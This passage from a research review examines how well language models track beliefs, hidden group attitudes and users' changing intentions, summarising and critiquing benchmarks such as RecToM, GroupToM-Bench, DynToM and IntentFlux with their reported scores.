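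So GPT-4 was inconsistent, and strict marking alone does not explain its low score. But it did quite well on the yes-or-no questions taken singly, so Kim and colleagues went too far in concluding that theory of mind had not emerged in these models in any form. The rerun does not show that GPT-5.5 was inconsistent, because it did not check whether answers about the same person agreed. A model that was right 92% of the time on each kind of question, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get the same "All" score as GPT-5.5.

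### Writing out what everyone believes

A model can also answer a question correctly but give a wrong account of who believes what. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob leaves. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but when asked to list all of Bob's beliefs, it may include the belief that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob has no reason to believe this, because he did not see her move the ball.

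OmniToM has models write out these lists for 895 short stories from an earlier test. In the first stage, a model reads a story and lists the facts, then every relevant belief of each character, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. In the second stage, it receives a finished list and labels each entry in seven ways, including whether the belief is true, how the character came to hold it, and whether the information is private, shared by some characters or public.

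Bawatneh and colleagues score the first stage by combining the proportion of the model's entries that match one in the answer key with the proportion of the key's entries that the model found. The best of the nine models they scored, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, got 61.6 out of 100. Models recovered the plain facts of a story more reliably than particular people's beliefs about them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall accuracy in the second stage, at 86%, but some of the labels are easy to guess. For instance, always choosing "neutral" for a story's context would be right 91.5% of the time. The label for who has access to the information was among the hardest, with scores between 56% and 75%. Most models had particular trouble with information shared by only some of the characters, which is the situation FANToM creates whenever someone leaves the room.

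Skill at listing beliefs was only loosely related to skill at answering questions. Gemma 3-27B ranked second of the nine models at writing out beliefs and last at answering ordinary questions about the same stories. Bawatneh and colleagues also found cases in which a model answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event she had missed.

These scores are better for comparing models than for judging how good any of them is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answer key for the 895 stories, but it scored only 73 when the researchers compared its lists with human annotators' lists for 21 other stories. GPT-5 decided which entries matched. When Llama 3.3-70B did the matching instead, the models' scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although their order hardly changed. There is no single correct way to divide a person's beliefs into a list, and a sensible belief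 that is missing from the key counts against the model.

Real speech brings further problems. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz had o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemma track two people's beliefs and goals through six recorded dialogues totalling 1,142 utterances. One person searched a building for coloured boxes while the other used an incomplete map to give directions over an audio link. For comparison, human annotators watched video from the searcher's head camera and recorded where she was and what she could see.

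More than half of o3-mini's discrepancies were beliefs or goals that the human record neither confirmed nor contradicted. For instance, it might add that the searcher now intended to follow the director's instructions, although nothing had indicated a change. The models' errors were most systematic when the task required spatial reasoning or the speakers hesitated and corrected themselves. Some differences were unavoidable because the models had only the transcript, and a searcher doesn't describe everything she sees.

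### Removing what a character missed

Perspective filtering removes from the transcript whatever a character did not witness, then asks the model the question using only what remains. Kailey did not hear what Linda said during the coffee break, so with that part removed, a model could answer questions about Kailey's beliefs simply by answering questions about the text.

An early version is SymbolicToM, by Sclar and colleagues. The program keeps a separate record of the world for each character, and another for what each character thinks each other character believes. After every sentence, it works out who witnessed the event and updates a record only if every character it tracks was a witness. In the trip example, Chloé reports the budget cut after Ben has left. The program would change the budget to €2,000 in Ana's record, in Chloé's, and in the records of what each of them thinks the other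 believes. Ben's record would still show €3,000, and so would the record of what Ana thinks Ben believes.

To find out what Ana thinks Ben believes the budget is, the program retrieves that last record and asks the language model, "What is the budget?" The model no longer has to reason about minds. This method raised GPT-3's accuracy on ToMi by 38 percentage points, to 92%.

Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, got much of the same benefit from two prompts, a method called SimToM. The model first lists the events the character knows about, then answers the original question given only those events. On ToMi's false-belief questions, where chance is 50%, GPT-4 scored 25.5% when it answered directly, 74% when it reasoned step by step and 88% with SimToM. GPT-3.5 scored 67%, 34% and 81%, so it did worse with step-by-step reasoning than when it answered directly. On BigToM, where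 GPT-4 already scored above 90% with step-by-step reasoning, SimToM made no real difference.

Two further experiments suggest that the models could often identify what a character knew when that was their only task, but were much worse at using this knowledge when the prompt also included the real state of affairs. When Wilf and colleagues put both steps into a single prompt for GPT-3.5, so that the full story was still there while it answered, most of the benefit disappeared. When people did the filtering instead of the model, the models came close to solving the tests.

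*Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) supports this reading. It added notes to ToMi and FANToM about what each character perceived, and tested eight models on perceptions and beliefs separately. The models inferred what a character had perceived reasonably well, but struggled to work out from that what the character believed. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake with the clear bag.

Part of the gain may come from the shorter text, because filtering also removes distractions unrelated to anyone's perspective. Models did better on FANToM's excerpts than on its full conversations for much the same reason.

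### Perspectives inside perspectives

Filtering for one person at a time is not enough to track second-order beliefs. In the version of the chocolate story where Maxi secretly watches through the window, he and his mother both witness the move, so SymbolicToM's rule would update the record of what she thinks he believes. But that record should not change, because she does not know he was watching.

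Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, deal with this by filtering repeatedly. Their method, RecToM, has four steps:

1. The model turns each sentence or message into simple facts, and the program keeps a running record of which facts hold.
2. It builds the mother's perspective by keeping what she could observe. For anything she could not observe, it carries forward the last state she knew of.
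3. It builds Maxi's perspective *from hers*, not from the full story. Maxi at the window does not appear in her perspective, so in this second filtering he misses the move.
4. The model answers a plain question, "Where is the chocolate?", from what remains.

The procedure can continue to a third or fourth person. Lei and colleagues also prove that it satisfies a standard logic of belief. This means, among other things, that nobody believes both a fact and its opposite, and that building Ana's perspective from within her own perspective gives the same perspective.

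They tried it with four recent models on 324 of FANToM's belief questions. The table gives the share of individual questions each model got right, a much more lenient measure than "All".

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | SimToM | RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.0% | 85.5% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.5% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 4-26B | 68.8% | 75.3% | 86.1% |

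With RecToM, GPT-5.4 made about a fifth as many mistakes as it did with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The gains were larger on Hi-ToM, a set of stories with questions up to the fourth order and 15 possible answers to each. GPT-5.4's accuracy there rose from 78% to 100%. Without help, it had answered every question about plain facts correctly but only 60% of the second-order ones, so its weakness was specific to nested beliefs.

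Lei and colleagues then removed the running record of facts, so that each perspective was only a list of the events a person had observed. GPT-5.4 scored 94.4% on FANToM in this form, so filtering alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement. The remaining third came from writing out the current state of affairs, so that the model did not have to reconstruct it from the events. GPT-5.4 did equally well whether ordinary code or the model itself updated the record. Evidently the model can keep the record itself, but it doesn't do so reliably unless required to.

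RecToM uses about 8,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) per FANToM question with GPT-5.4, compared with 900 for step-by-step reasoning. It also needs the task to supply rules about who can observe what. In Hi-ToM, for example, everybody notices when somebody enters or leaves a room. An office chat doesn't come with such rules, and a participant may be present but not reading, or may scroll up later to read what they missed.

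Once filtering had stopped models from simply answering with the facts, most of their remaining mistakes on FANToM were about who had heard what. Models answered as if someone who arrived near the end of a discussion had heard all of it. They also answered as if latecomers knew about earlier remarks when the later conversation was on a related subject. Claude Opus 4.8 made the same mistake with Nathaniel.

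### When people hide what they think

So far, a person's words have been a fair guide to what she believes, but in groups they often aren't. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloé would all rather stay at home, but each agrees to go to the mountains, believing the other two are keen. They will book a trip that nobody wants. Management researchers call this the Abilene paradox, and a reader who takes every message at face value will miss it.

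*GroupToM-Bench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such situations with 240 scenarios, each with a dialogue and a generated picture of the scene. The questions have seven levels. The first three ask what an individual believes, wants and intends to do. The other four ask whether there is hidden tension in the group, how factors such as rank distort what people say, what the group will end up doing, and why. Five of the levels use multiple-choice questions with four options, one or more of which may be right, and a model has to select exactly the right combination. A random guess therefore has a 1 in 15 (6.7%) chance of being right.

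People scored about 90% at every level. The 11 models did markedly worse on groups than on individuals.

| | Individuals (average of levels 1–3) | Groups (average of levels 4–7) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.2% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.6% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5 | 74.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3 VL-8B | 70.6% | 43.3% |

The averages mix two kinds of marking, because GPT-5 graded the written answers at levels 5 and 7, including its own, from 0 to 100. But the drop also appears within the multiple-choice questions, where GPT-5 scored 72.3% on what individuals intended and 45.0% on what the group would do.

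Tang and colleagues examined 100 wrong predictions of group outcomes by GPT-4o and Qwen3 VL-8B. The most common mistake was predicting that the group would reach a sensible agreement, which accounted for 48% of GPT-4o's errors and 61% of Qwen's. They interpret this as the models adding up individual intentions without accounting for social pressure. They also say safety training may make models less likely to predict bad outcomes.

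The test cannot exclude the simpler explanation that models fail because they expect consensus. Its scenarios centre on points where straightforward reasoning about the participants gives the wrong prediction. A group that appears to agree on a restaurant usually does agree, so a model that expects consensus may be right about most meetings and still fail here. Similarly, a model that always assumed a false belief could get full marks on Kosinski's first 40 stories. To check this explanation, the test would need many similar-looking scenarios in which the agreement is real.

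The pictures added little. Without them, GPT-4o lost 1.9 points on average and people lost 4.0, so both were working mainly from the dialogue.

*MeetingToM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on recorded meetings from the AMI Meeting Corpus, with questions about what a participant is thinking, whom a speaker is addressing and whether the group has really reached a consensus. Wang and colleagues report that current models have difficulty using non-verbal cues, inferring attitudes that people keep to themselves and telling real agreement from agreement under pressure. Recordings are less artificial than invented scenarios, but their correct answers are less certain. Someone inventing a scenario can decide that a silent character disagrees, whereas someone annotating a recording has to judge this from the outside, as the model does.

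## Can models follow how a person's beliefs and intentions change?

A reader who follows Ana through the trip chat has to notice that she has dropped the idea of going to the beach and remember that she once wanted to go. Since 2024, researchers have built observer tests of this kind of tracking.

### What ideal tracking would look like

People often change their minds without saying so. Suppose Ana asks for a beach hotel, then later asks how long the drive to the Alps takes. She may now want to go to the mountains instead, or she may just be curious.

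One way to weigh such a hint is Bayesian inverse planning. Planning leads from what a person wants to what she does. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand one another by running this in reverse, from what a person does to what she probably wants. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(aim, given the remark) ∝ P(remark, given the aim) × P(aim beforehand)

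If a person's aims can change, an observer has to allow for that before weighing each new remark. Suppose Ana wants either the beach or the mountains, the observer is 90% sure she wants the beach, and there is a 10% chance that she switches from one turn to the next.

1. Ana now wants the beach if she wanted it and stayed with it, or if she wanted the mountains and switched. That gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the mountains have risen from 0.10 to 0.18 before she says anything.
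2. Suppose her question about the Alps is eight times likelier from someone who wants the mountains. The mountains then get 0.18 × 8 = 1.44, against 0.82 for the beach, and 1.44 ÷ (1.44 + 0.82) is about 0.64.

A reader who thought that aims never change would give the mountains a probability of 0.47 and still lean towards the beach. A reader who started from even odds and considered only the latest remark would give the mountains a probability of 0.89.

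The reader can use the same numbers to estimate what Ana wanted one turn earlier. After hearing the question, the reader should put the probability that she wanted the beach then at 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 8) ÷ 2.26, or about 0.68. So an ideal reader thinks she probably wanted the beach then but probably wants the mountains now.

People in real conversations don't supply figures like the 0.1 or the "eight times". *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to estimate them. The model suggests what the person might believe or want and judges how likely her behaviour would be if each possibility were true. A program then combines the estimates by Bayes' rule, starting with the latest event and bringing in earlier ones only if the answer is still too uncertain.

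Baker and colleagues tested their account in two experiments, each with 16 participants who watched a dot move through a maze with three possible goals. Participants rated how likely each goal was, either at the point the dot had reached or at an earlier point on a longer path they had seen. The table shows how closely four sets of assumptions matched these ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

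| Assumption about the dot | Current goal | Earlier goal |
|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| It has one fixed goal but may stop somewhere on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Its goal occasionally changes | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Only its latest move counts | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The last rule did almost as well as the best one because the latest move usually indicated the right goal. It failed when the dot had gone the long way round a wall, ignoring a gap, and its latest moves fitted two goals equally well. People rated the goal that explained the detour nearly twice as likely as the other. Similarly, if the last thing a person says always reveals the answer, a test of language models cannot show whether a model used the earlier conversation.

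### Bargaining over firewood

An estimate of what someone wants can also change even when what they want stays the same. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses 395 conversations in which pairs of people played campsite neighbours dividing up food, water and firewood. As the bargaining proceeds, the model has to identify how each person ranks the three items and how each thinks the other ranks them.

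In one conversation, a participant says that he really needs food, then a round later asks for all three packages of firewood and only one of food. The annotators changed his top priority from food to firewood, but the organisers of the original game had given each player a fixed ranking before it began. The test therefore measures here whether a reader revises a first impression, as in the version of the Bayesian problem without switching.

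The June 2023 release of GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 63.3% of the rankings right and 58.2% of the rankings that one person attributed to the other. Three graduate students scored 91.1% on both. GPT-4 got every ranking right in only 17.7% of conversations, and every attributed ranking in 14.2%, compared with 75.4% for the students.

Chan and colleagues conclude from these whole-conversation scores that the models could not track changing mental states, but the scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Conversations average six rounds, so a reader who was right 63% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, would get no more than about 6% of them completely right. GPT-4 evidently followed some conversations from start to finish, probably the easier ones, and lost track in others.

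Some of GPT-4's mistakes also had little to do with reasoning about mental states. When the researchers asked about the first, second and third priorities in separate questions, its accuracy fell from 63% to 40%. It sometimes named the first and third correctly but said the conversation gave no information about the second.

The test also has questions about intentions, but these concern the purpose of a single message, such as building rapport or pointing out a need. They do not measure whether a model can follow an intention from one round to the next.

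### Changes across five scenes

*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DynToM, a test whose characters change over five linked scenes. GPT-4-Turbo first planned what the main character would believe, feel, intend and do in each scene, with a reason for every change, and then wrote the scenes. Human annotators rated the results, and the researchers discarded those with low ratings.

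In one story, John teaches people at a community centre to operate machinery. He believes that his colleague Beverly looks down on him because he has less formal education, and he intends to prove himself. After she praises his work, he believes that she respects him, and he intends to plan classes with her. By the third scene, he fears that she expects too much, and he intends to talk to her about his limits.

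There are 1,100 such contexts with 71 questions each, or 78,100 questions in total. Some ask about one scene, such as what John intends in scene 2. The others ask whether something changed between two scenes, why it changed, or how it developed over all five. Ten graduate students answered a sample of the questions for comparison.

| | Beliefs, one scene | Beliefs, changes | Intentions, one scene | Intentions, changes | All questions |
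|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.8% | 77.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 44.5% | 87.5% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 65.8% | 40.2% | 82.8% | 42.0% | 57.1% |
| Average of ten models | 41.7% | 25.8% | 45.0% | 24.0% | 33.0% |

The May 2024 release of GPT-4o did better than people at naming an intention in a single scene, but 22 points worse than people on changes of intention. The single-scene result is unsurprising because the description that opens each scene often states the character's mental state outright, so a model can answer many of these questions by finding the right sentence. For example, one description begins with the statement that John feels insecure about his education.

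The drop is harder to interpret because the questions about change differ in other ways. Questions about causes make up 44% of the test, and the published example has 16 options, so a random guess would be right only about 6% of the time. Yet the instruction in the prompt was to reply with "a, b, c or d".

That example also has more than one reasonable answer. The question is why Melissa's emotion changed after she talked to Jerry, and the answer marked correct is that a positive interaction with him affected her emotions. Another option is that the conversation influenced her belief. In the story, she came to believe that some people cared about her, which made her feel more optimistic, so the second answer arguably explains more than the first.

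The lowest scores are probably weak evidence about theory of mind. DeepSeek-V2 got 7.2% overall and 2.8% on questions about what a character did in a single scene, where guessing among eight options would be right 12.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues ran the small "Lite" version and required every model to answer in a fixed computer-readable format, so many of DeepSeek's replies may have been unusable rather than wrong. Their headline gap of 44.7 points between people and models includes this score, while the gap between people and GPT-4o was 13.7 points.

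A further experiment gives better evidence that change itself causes difficulty. The researchers lengthened some stories to seven scenes, and GPT-4o's accuracy was 56% on the first change, 26% on the third and 34% on the last. When they cut everything after the fourth scene, its accuracy on the third change rose to 47%, while its accuracy on the first hardly moved. Shortening the text therefore did not make every change easier. Either the later scenes had interfered with the third change, or GPT-4o found that change more easily once it came at the end.

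### Newer models and the reasons for a change

Much stronger models have since been tested on part of DynToM. *Beyond Large Language Models* (Wang and Tong, October 2026) used 1,420 of its questions, from 20 contexts. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored highest of the four general models, with 84.4%. That is above the 77.7% that people scored in 2025, although the models were tested on a much smaller set of stories.

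However, Gemini scored only 43.8% on questions about why something had changed. The paper's percentages are consistent with a total of 320 such questions. If so, Gemini made about 180 of its 222 mistakes on them and answered about 96% of the other questions correctly. It could nearly always tell what a character thought and whether that had changed, but it often failed to pick the expected reason.

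Some of those failures may come from rival answers like the one about Melissa. But Wang and Tong built a system that got 97.5% of the same questions right by having a language model write out a character's interpretations and feelings event by event, so the answer key does follow a consistent pattern. That pattern may reflect how people's minds change, or only how GPT-4-Turbo described the reasons when it planned the stories.

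Wang and Tong also wrote pairs of stories that were identical except for one early detail that should change how the person interprets everything afterwards. Gemini-3.8-Flash still distinguished the two versions of the person at the end, though less sharply than the human annotators did. GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash interpreted the two versions more and more similarly as the stories went on. This is the most direct evidence that some models from 2026 lose track of a person's history. The design is good because the latest event is the same in both versions, so a model cannot work out the answer from that event alone.

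In another of their tests, models predicted a person's thoughts and actions over a series of events. Gemini got 73.8% of the individual predictions right but only 16.7% of the series completely right. The procedure exaggerates the difference because it added each model's predicted action to the story as a fact, so one mistake could lead to others. The researchers wrote these stories themselves to show the advantages of their system, and 16.7% could mean as few as one correct series out of six.

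### Remembering what someone used to think

DToM-Track, a multiple-choice test by Nguyen and colleagues, has separate questions about the belief a person holds now and the one it replaced. Random guessing would score 25%. Two copies of Llama 3-70B play characters in a conversation, each with private thoughts that the other cannot see. The researchers decide beforehand when one character will change its mind, so they know what that character believed before and after.

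In their example, Alex wants a table for an anniversary dinner and assumes the restaurant takes same-day bookings. Ben, the manager, tells him bookings need 24 hours' notice. The model then has to say what Alex believed before, what he believes now and when his belief changed.

| Model | Earlier belief | Current belief | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 40.9% | 71.3% | 76.1% |
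| Mistral Large | 40.0% | 65.7% | 75.1% |
| Ministral 3-14B | 30.0% | 64.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.6% | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 15.6% | 55.0% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 12.1% | 57.9% | 47.2% |
| Average | 27.7% | 63.9% | 67.5% |

All six models identified the current belief far more reliably than the earlier one. Only 340 of the test's 5,794 questions are about earlier beliefs, but random guessing would almost never score below 18% on that many. So the two smallest Llama models must have favoured a particular wrong answer, most likely the current belief, which is one of the options in the example about Alex.

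The higher scores are weak evidence that the models track changes in belief. A program that returned the last thing Alex had said about bookings would get his current belief right and his earlier one wrong, which is roughly what the small models did. The researchers also had the characters signal each change with phrases such as "Actually" or "I just realized", so a model could often find the change by looking for the phrase.

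The models did better on some other questions about the past, averaging 50% when a question named a turn and asked what someone believed at that point. Those questions include beliefs that nobody later revised, so the difference is consistent with a belief becoming harder to recover once another has replaced it. But the wording also differs, and some models may have misinterpreted "before the update". Some characters may also never have stated the old belief before correcting it, so the reader would have to infer it from the correction. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to filter out questions that the conversation could not answer, but they did not test how hard the remaining questions were for people.

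The questions cover beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge, and 28% concern intentions. The main results combine all five categories, so they do not show whether a replaced intention is harder to recall than a replaced belief.

### Do models forget the way people do?

Nguyen and colleagues compare their result to two effects in human memory, recency (giving too much weight to the latest information) and interference (related memories disrupting each other). Since no people took the test, the comparison rests only on a general resemblance, and the researchers list a human study as a next step.

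The maze experiments provide some human evidence. When people looked back over a finished path, their ratings closely matched an account in which goals change. They did not simply project the final goal onto the earlier stages. Seeing the dot's whole trail on the screen made the task easier, but a language model also has the whole transcript available.

Research on plain lists tests interference more directly, and it mostly suggests the opposite. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models long lists that repeatedly assigned new values to the same categories. For example, "visual art" might be impressionism at first, then baroque, then something else. The models had to report either the first value or the latest one.

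With three values per category, the models averaged about 94% accuracy on both the first and latest values. With 300, accuracy fell to 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Over the whole range, all 39 models were better at recalling the first value. In similar experiments with people, new information usually disrupts memory of old information more than the reverse. *Unable to Forget* (2025) also found that models asked for the latest value often returned one that had been overwritten, even though the right answer was near the end of the text. Telling them to disregard the earlier values barely helped.

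Language models therefore have no general bias towards recent information. But DToM-Track's conversations last only about ten turns, so the results for three values are the closest comparison. With three values, Llama 3.1-8B recalled the first one only 59% of the time, while o1, o3 and GPT-5 always recalled it. Llama 3.1-8B was also the worst of the six models at naming earlier beliefs. It may have trouble recalling any information that has been replaced, not just beliefs, and the stronger models may not share this problem.

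Llama 3.2-3B recalled none of the first values when each category had three values, but 76% when each had 300. No theory of memory predicts this, and the model may have misunderstood the shorter task, so results from these lists call for caution.

In a long conversation, the opposite mistake of holding on to early information too firmly may be the greater risk. A model that does this would still answer that Ana wants the beach. The same mistake matters when a user revises a request to an assistant. Models differ greatly here. OpenAI's o1 tied for the top score on first values but ranked 35th of 39 on latest values, while Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on both.

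*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning (2026)* points out that existing theory-of-mind tests follow people only over short sequences, with few indications of time. A longer version of DToM-Track could show which of the two mistakes models make about people. It would also need control questions about plain facts that had changed, such as a hotel's old price, to distinguish trouble with beliefs from trouble with memory.

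## Do assistants keep up when a user changes their mind?

An observer test can show that a model has noticed Ana's switch from the beach to the mountains, but only a participant test can show whether it would then book the cabin. In most participant tests, the user is a scripted computer program, so the researchers know what the user wants at every point and can usually check the final result automatically.

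### Changed bookings and requests in pieces

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Exploring Conversational Adaptability*, built 8,001 conversations from an existing collection of dialogues about trains, hotels, restaurants and outings. In one, the user asks for a college to visit, then changes this to a park. Several messages later, the user asks the model what type of attraction they want, and the model should answer "park".

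When the user introduced the new request with only a phrase such as "in fact", early-2024 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered correctly 72.6% and 66.5% of the time. When the user also said that the first request was a mistake, and a scripted reply from the assistant confirmed the change, the scores rose to 80.1% and 76.0%.

Chen and Huang suggest that GPT-4 did worse because OpenAI had trained it more thoroughly to resist manipulation, which made it slower to accept corrections. Their results give this little support. When they swapped the two requests so that the college came last, GPT-4 followed the later request slightly more often than GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4 may instead have been better at picking up any clues that still pointed to the original request, since the researchers inserted a correction but left the rest of each conversation unchanged. However, they noticed few such clues.

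The wording of the correction mattered more than which model was used. GPT-3.5 scored 50.5% when the user said little more than "In fact, park", and 76.9% when the user also named the choice she was dropping and the assistant confirmed the change.

A model can lose track of a request even if the user never changes it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete requests into pieces and had GPT-4o-mini play a user who revealed at most one piece per message. In one request, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The answer is five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers before then will give three hours and have to correct it later.

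The 15 models averaged about 90% when they received the whole request at once and 65% when it came in pieces. Models kept 95% of their original performance when the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, so the splitting itself did little harm. Results were also much less predictable when the request came in pieces. A model's best and worst results over ten attempts at the same request differed by about 50 points on average. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer before they had all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own wrong answers.

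This complicates every later test. If a user's requirements arrive gradually, models will do worse whether or not the user ever changes her mind.

### A conversation built backwards

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) added real changes of mind. It represents what a user wants at any moment as an intent state with four parts: the task, its details, the details revealed so far, and the correct answer. Three kinds of transition can change this state.

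- **Reveal:** the user mentions a detail she had in mind all along. The task and its details stay the same, and only the set of revealed details grows.
- **Revise:** the user changes the value of a detail she has already mentioned.
- **Switch:** the user moves to a different task, and the details that both tasks share carry over.

The table follows one booking, adapted from the paper's restaurant example.

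| User's message | Transition | Task | Details in the user's mind | Revealed so far | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find me a restaurant in Manhattan. | Start | Find a restaurant | Manhattan, vegan | Manhattan | A vegan restaurant in Manhattan |
| I forgot to mention, I'm vegan. | Reveal | Find a restaurant | Manhattan, vegan | Manhattan, vegan | A vegan restaurant in Manhattan |
| Wait, make that Brooklyn. | Revise | Find a restaurant | Brooklyn, vegan | Brooklyn, vegan | A vegan restaurant in Brooklyn |
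| Now book a table there for two. | Switch | Book a table | Brooklyn, vegan, two people, 7 pm | Brooklyn, vegan, two people | A vegan meal in Brooklyn for two at 7 pm |
| One more thing, it's for 7 pm. | Reveal | Book a table | Brooklyn, vegan, two people, 7 pm | All four | A vegan meal in Brooklyn for two at 7 pm |

Tack and colleagues build these conversations backward from a complete task in an existing test, which here would be the booking in the last row. GPT 5.1 invents a wrong value for the user to correct later, such as Manhattan, and a related task for her to do first, such as finding a restaurant. A program then spreads the details over several messages. By the last message, the task and all its details match the original test, so the original grader still works. The researchers discard an invented task if its extra details would change the final answer.

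The method is inexpensive and its scoring is reliable, but it covers only the last reply. A model that recommended a restaurant in the wrong borough halfway through the conversation would lose no points if it got the final booking right.

Most of the nine models did worse after six transitions, two of each kind. The table lists five of the models, with the score for a single complete request first and the score for the conversation second.

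| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | Search (BrowseComp+) | Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% → 82.0% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 67% | 50% → 33% | 84% → 0% |
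| GPT 5.1 | 98.0% → 82.0% | 72% → 66% | 49% → 34% | 72% → 0% |

GPT 5.5's score fell far more on school maths than on repairing real software, although the maths is much easier. The software test had only 50 tasks, so the drop there amounts to three tasks.

The scores of 0% are weak evidence of whether the models understood the user, because at least some of them come from a limit on tool calls. For each message, a model could make up to 100 tool calls, such as opening or searching a file. Several models, including GPT 5.1, reached the limit, mostly by looking through files. Tack and colleagues doubled the limit for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which ran out more easily, and those two scored 72% and 76%.

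### Corrections and switches

A user who changes her mind may correct a detail of her request (a revision) or ask for something else (a switch). Models handle revisions much better than switches. On school maths, GPT 5.5 scored 97.0% after two revisions, four problems in 200 below its single-turn score, and 87.5% after two switches. On database queries, its score fell by three points after two revisions and by 15 after two switches.

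Search was an exception. GPT 5.5 scored 61% after revisions and 62% after switches, but 46% when the user only revealed details one at a time. That is lower than its 57% with all six transitions, which suggests results from 100 questions are rather noisy.

On school maths, GPT 5.1's score fell when conversations contained more transitions, but not when they were merely longer. It scored 87.0% in four-message conversations with one transition of each kind. Adding three messages that repeated earlier ones barely changed the score (87.5%), whereas adding three more transitions lowered it to 82.0%.

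Tack and colleagues also tested GPT 5.1's literal theory of mind by stopping it after each message and asking what the user currently wanted. It answered correctly 96% of the time with two revisions and 82% with two switches. It solved 96.5% and 87.0% of the maths problems in those conditions, so it made mistakes about as often in solving the problems as in identifying what the user wanted. The two kinds of mistake may have occurred in different conversations, but the figures are not evidence that GPT 5.1 usually identified what the user wanted and then failed to act on it.

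Switches may be harder because the user doesn't say which earlier details still apply. In one database conversation, the user asks for a list of customers, then says she wants the count instead. The assistant has to assume she still means women born before 1950 in the district of Sokolov. Most people would probably assume the same. They might find some of the other switches unclear, but Tack and colleagues did not test people.

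### Requirements that no longer apply

A user can also withdraw a requirement without replacing it. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) included this case in a test called IntentFlux. They treat a request as a set of separate requirements, which the user can edit by adding, deleting or replacing one.

The edits leave two kinds of outdated information in the conversation. A variant is an earlier value of a requirement that the user later changes, such as Manhattan when she then switches to Brooklyn. A decoy is an extra requirement that she later withdraws, such as outdoor seating. The researchers keep a decoy only if following it would change the grader's verdict, so that an assistant that follows it can't get full marks.

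The main test set has 125 tasks, including programming, maths, database queries, tool use and summaries. Each requirement can have up to one variant in easy conversations, three in medium ones and five in hard ones, and the same limits apply to the number of decoys in each conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.2% of the tasks fully correct when it received the final request in a single message. Its score fell to 34.4% in easy conversations, 24.0% in medium ones and 18.4% in hard ones. The other seven models scored between 19.2% and 26.4% in hard conversations.

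The single-message score makes Claude Opus 4.7 look weaker than it was, because the set includes 42 captioning and summarising tasks on which a perfect score is almost impossible. Gemini 3.5 Flash got none of them fully correct in either condition. If the same was true of Claude Opus 4.7, it solved 74 of the other 83 tasks from a single message and 23 in hard conversations, a fall from 89% to 28%.

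Hard conversations are also longer, averaging 37 turns in a larger trial, compared with 13 for easy ones. To check whether length was the problem, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the final request at the start, then followed it with user messages confirming that nothing had changed. The model's average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.734 in this test, compared with 0.778 from a single message and 0.469 from conversations of the same length with revisions. The paper does not state the difficulty level for this comparison.

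So length alone does not explain most of the loss. But the user in the control never changed her mind and also stated all her requirements in one message. The gap of 0.265 between the two long conversations must therefore include the loss from receiving a request in pieces, which Laban and colleagues had already shown to be large. The 21 maths problems in the set showed no such gap, with a score of 0.667 in both kinds of long conversation.

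### How much of the loss comes from changing one's mind?

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects using Intent-Eval, a test with 414 tasks in programming, maths, database queries and tool use. In one problem, a user is buying four bags for a total of $300, then proposes buying two instead. In one version she accepts the change, making the correct answer $150, and in another she rejects it, so the answer is still $300. In two other versions she proposes no change. She reveals the request in pieces in both, and in one she also asks two clarifying questions that change nothing.

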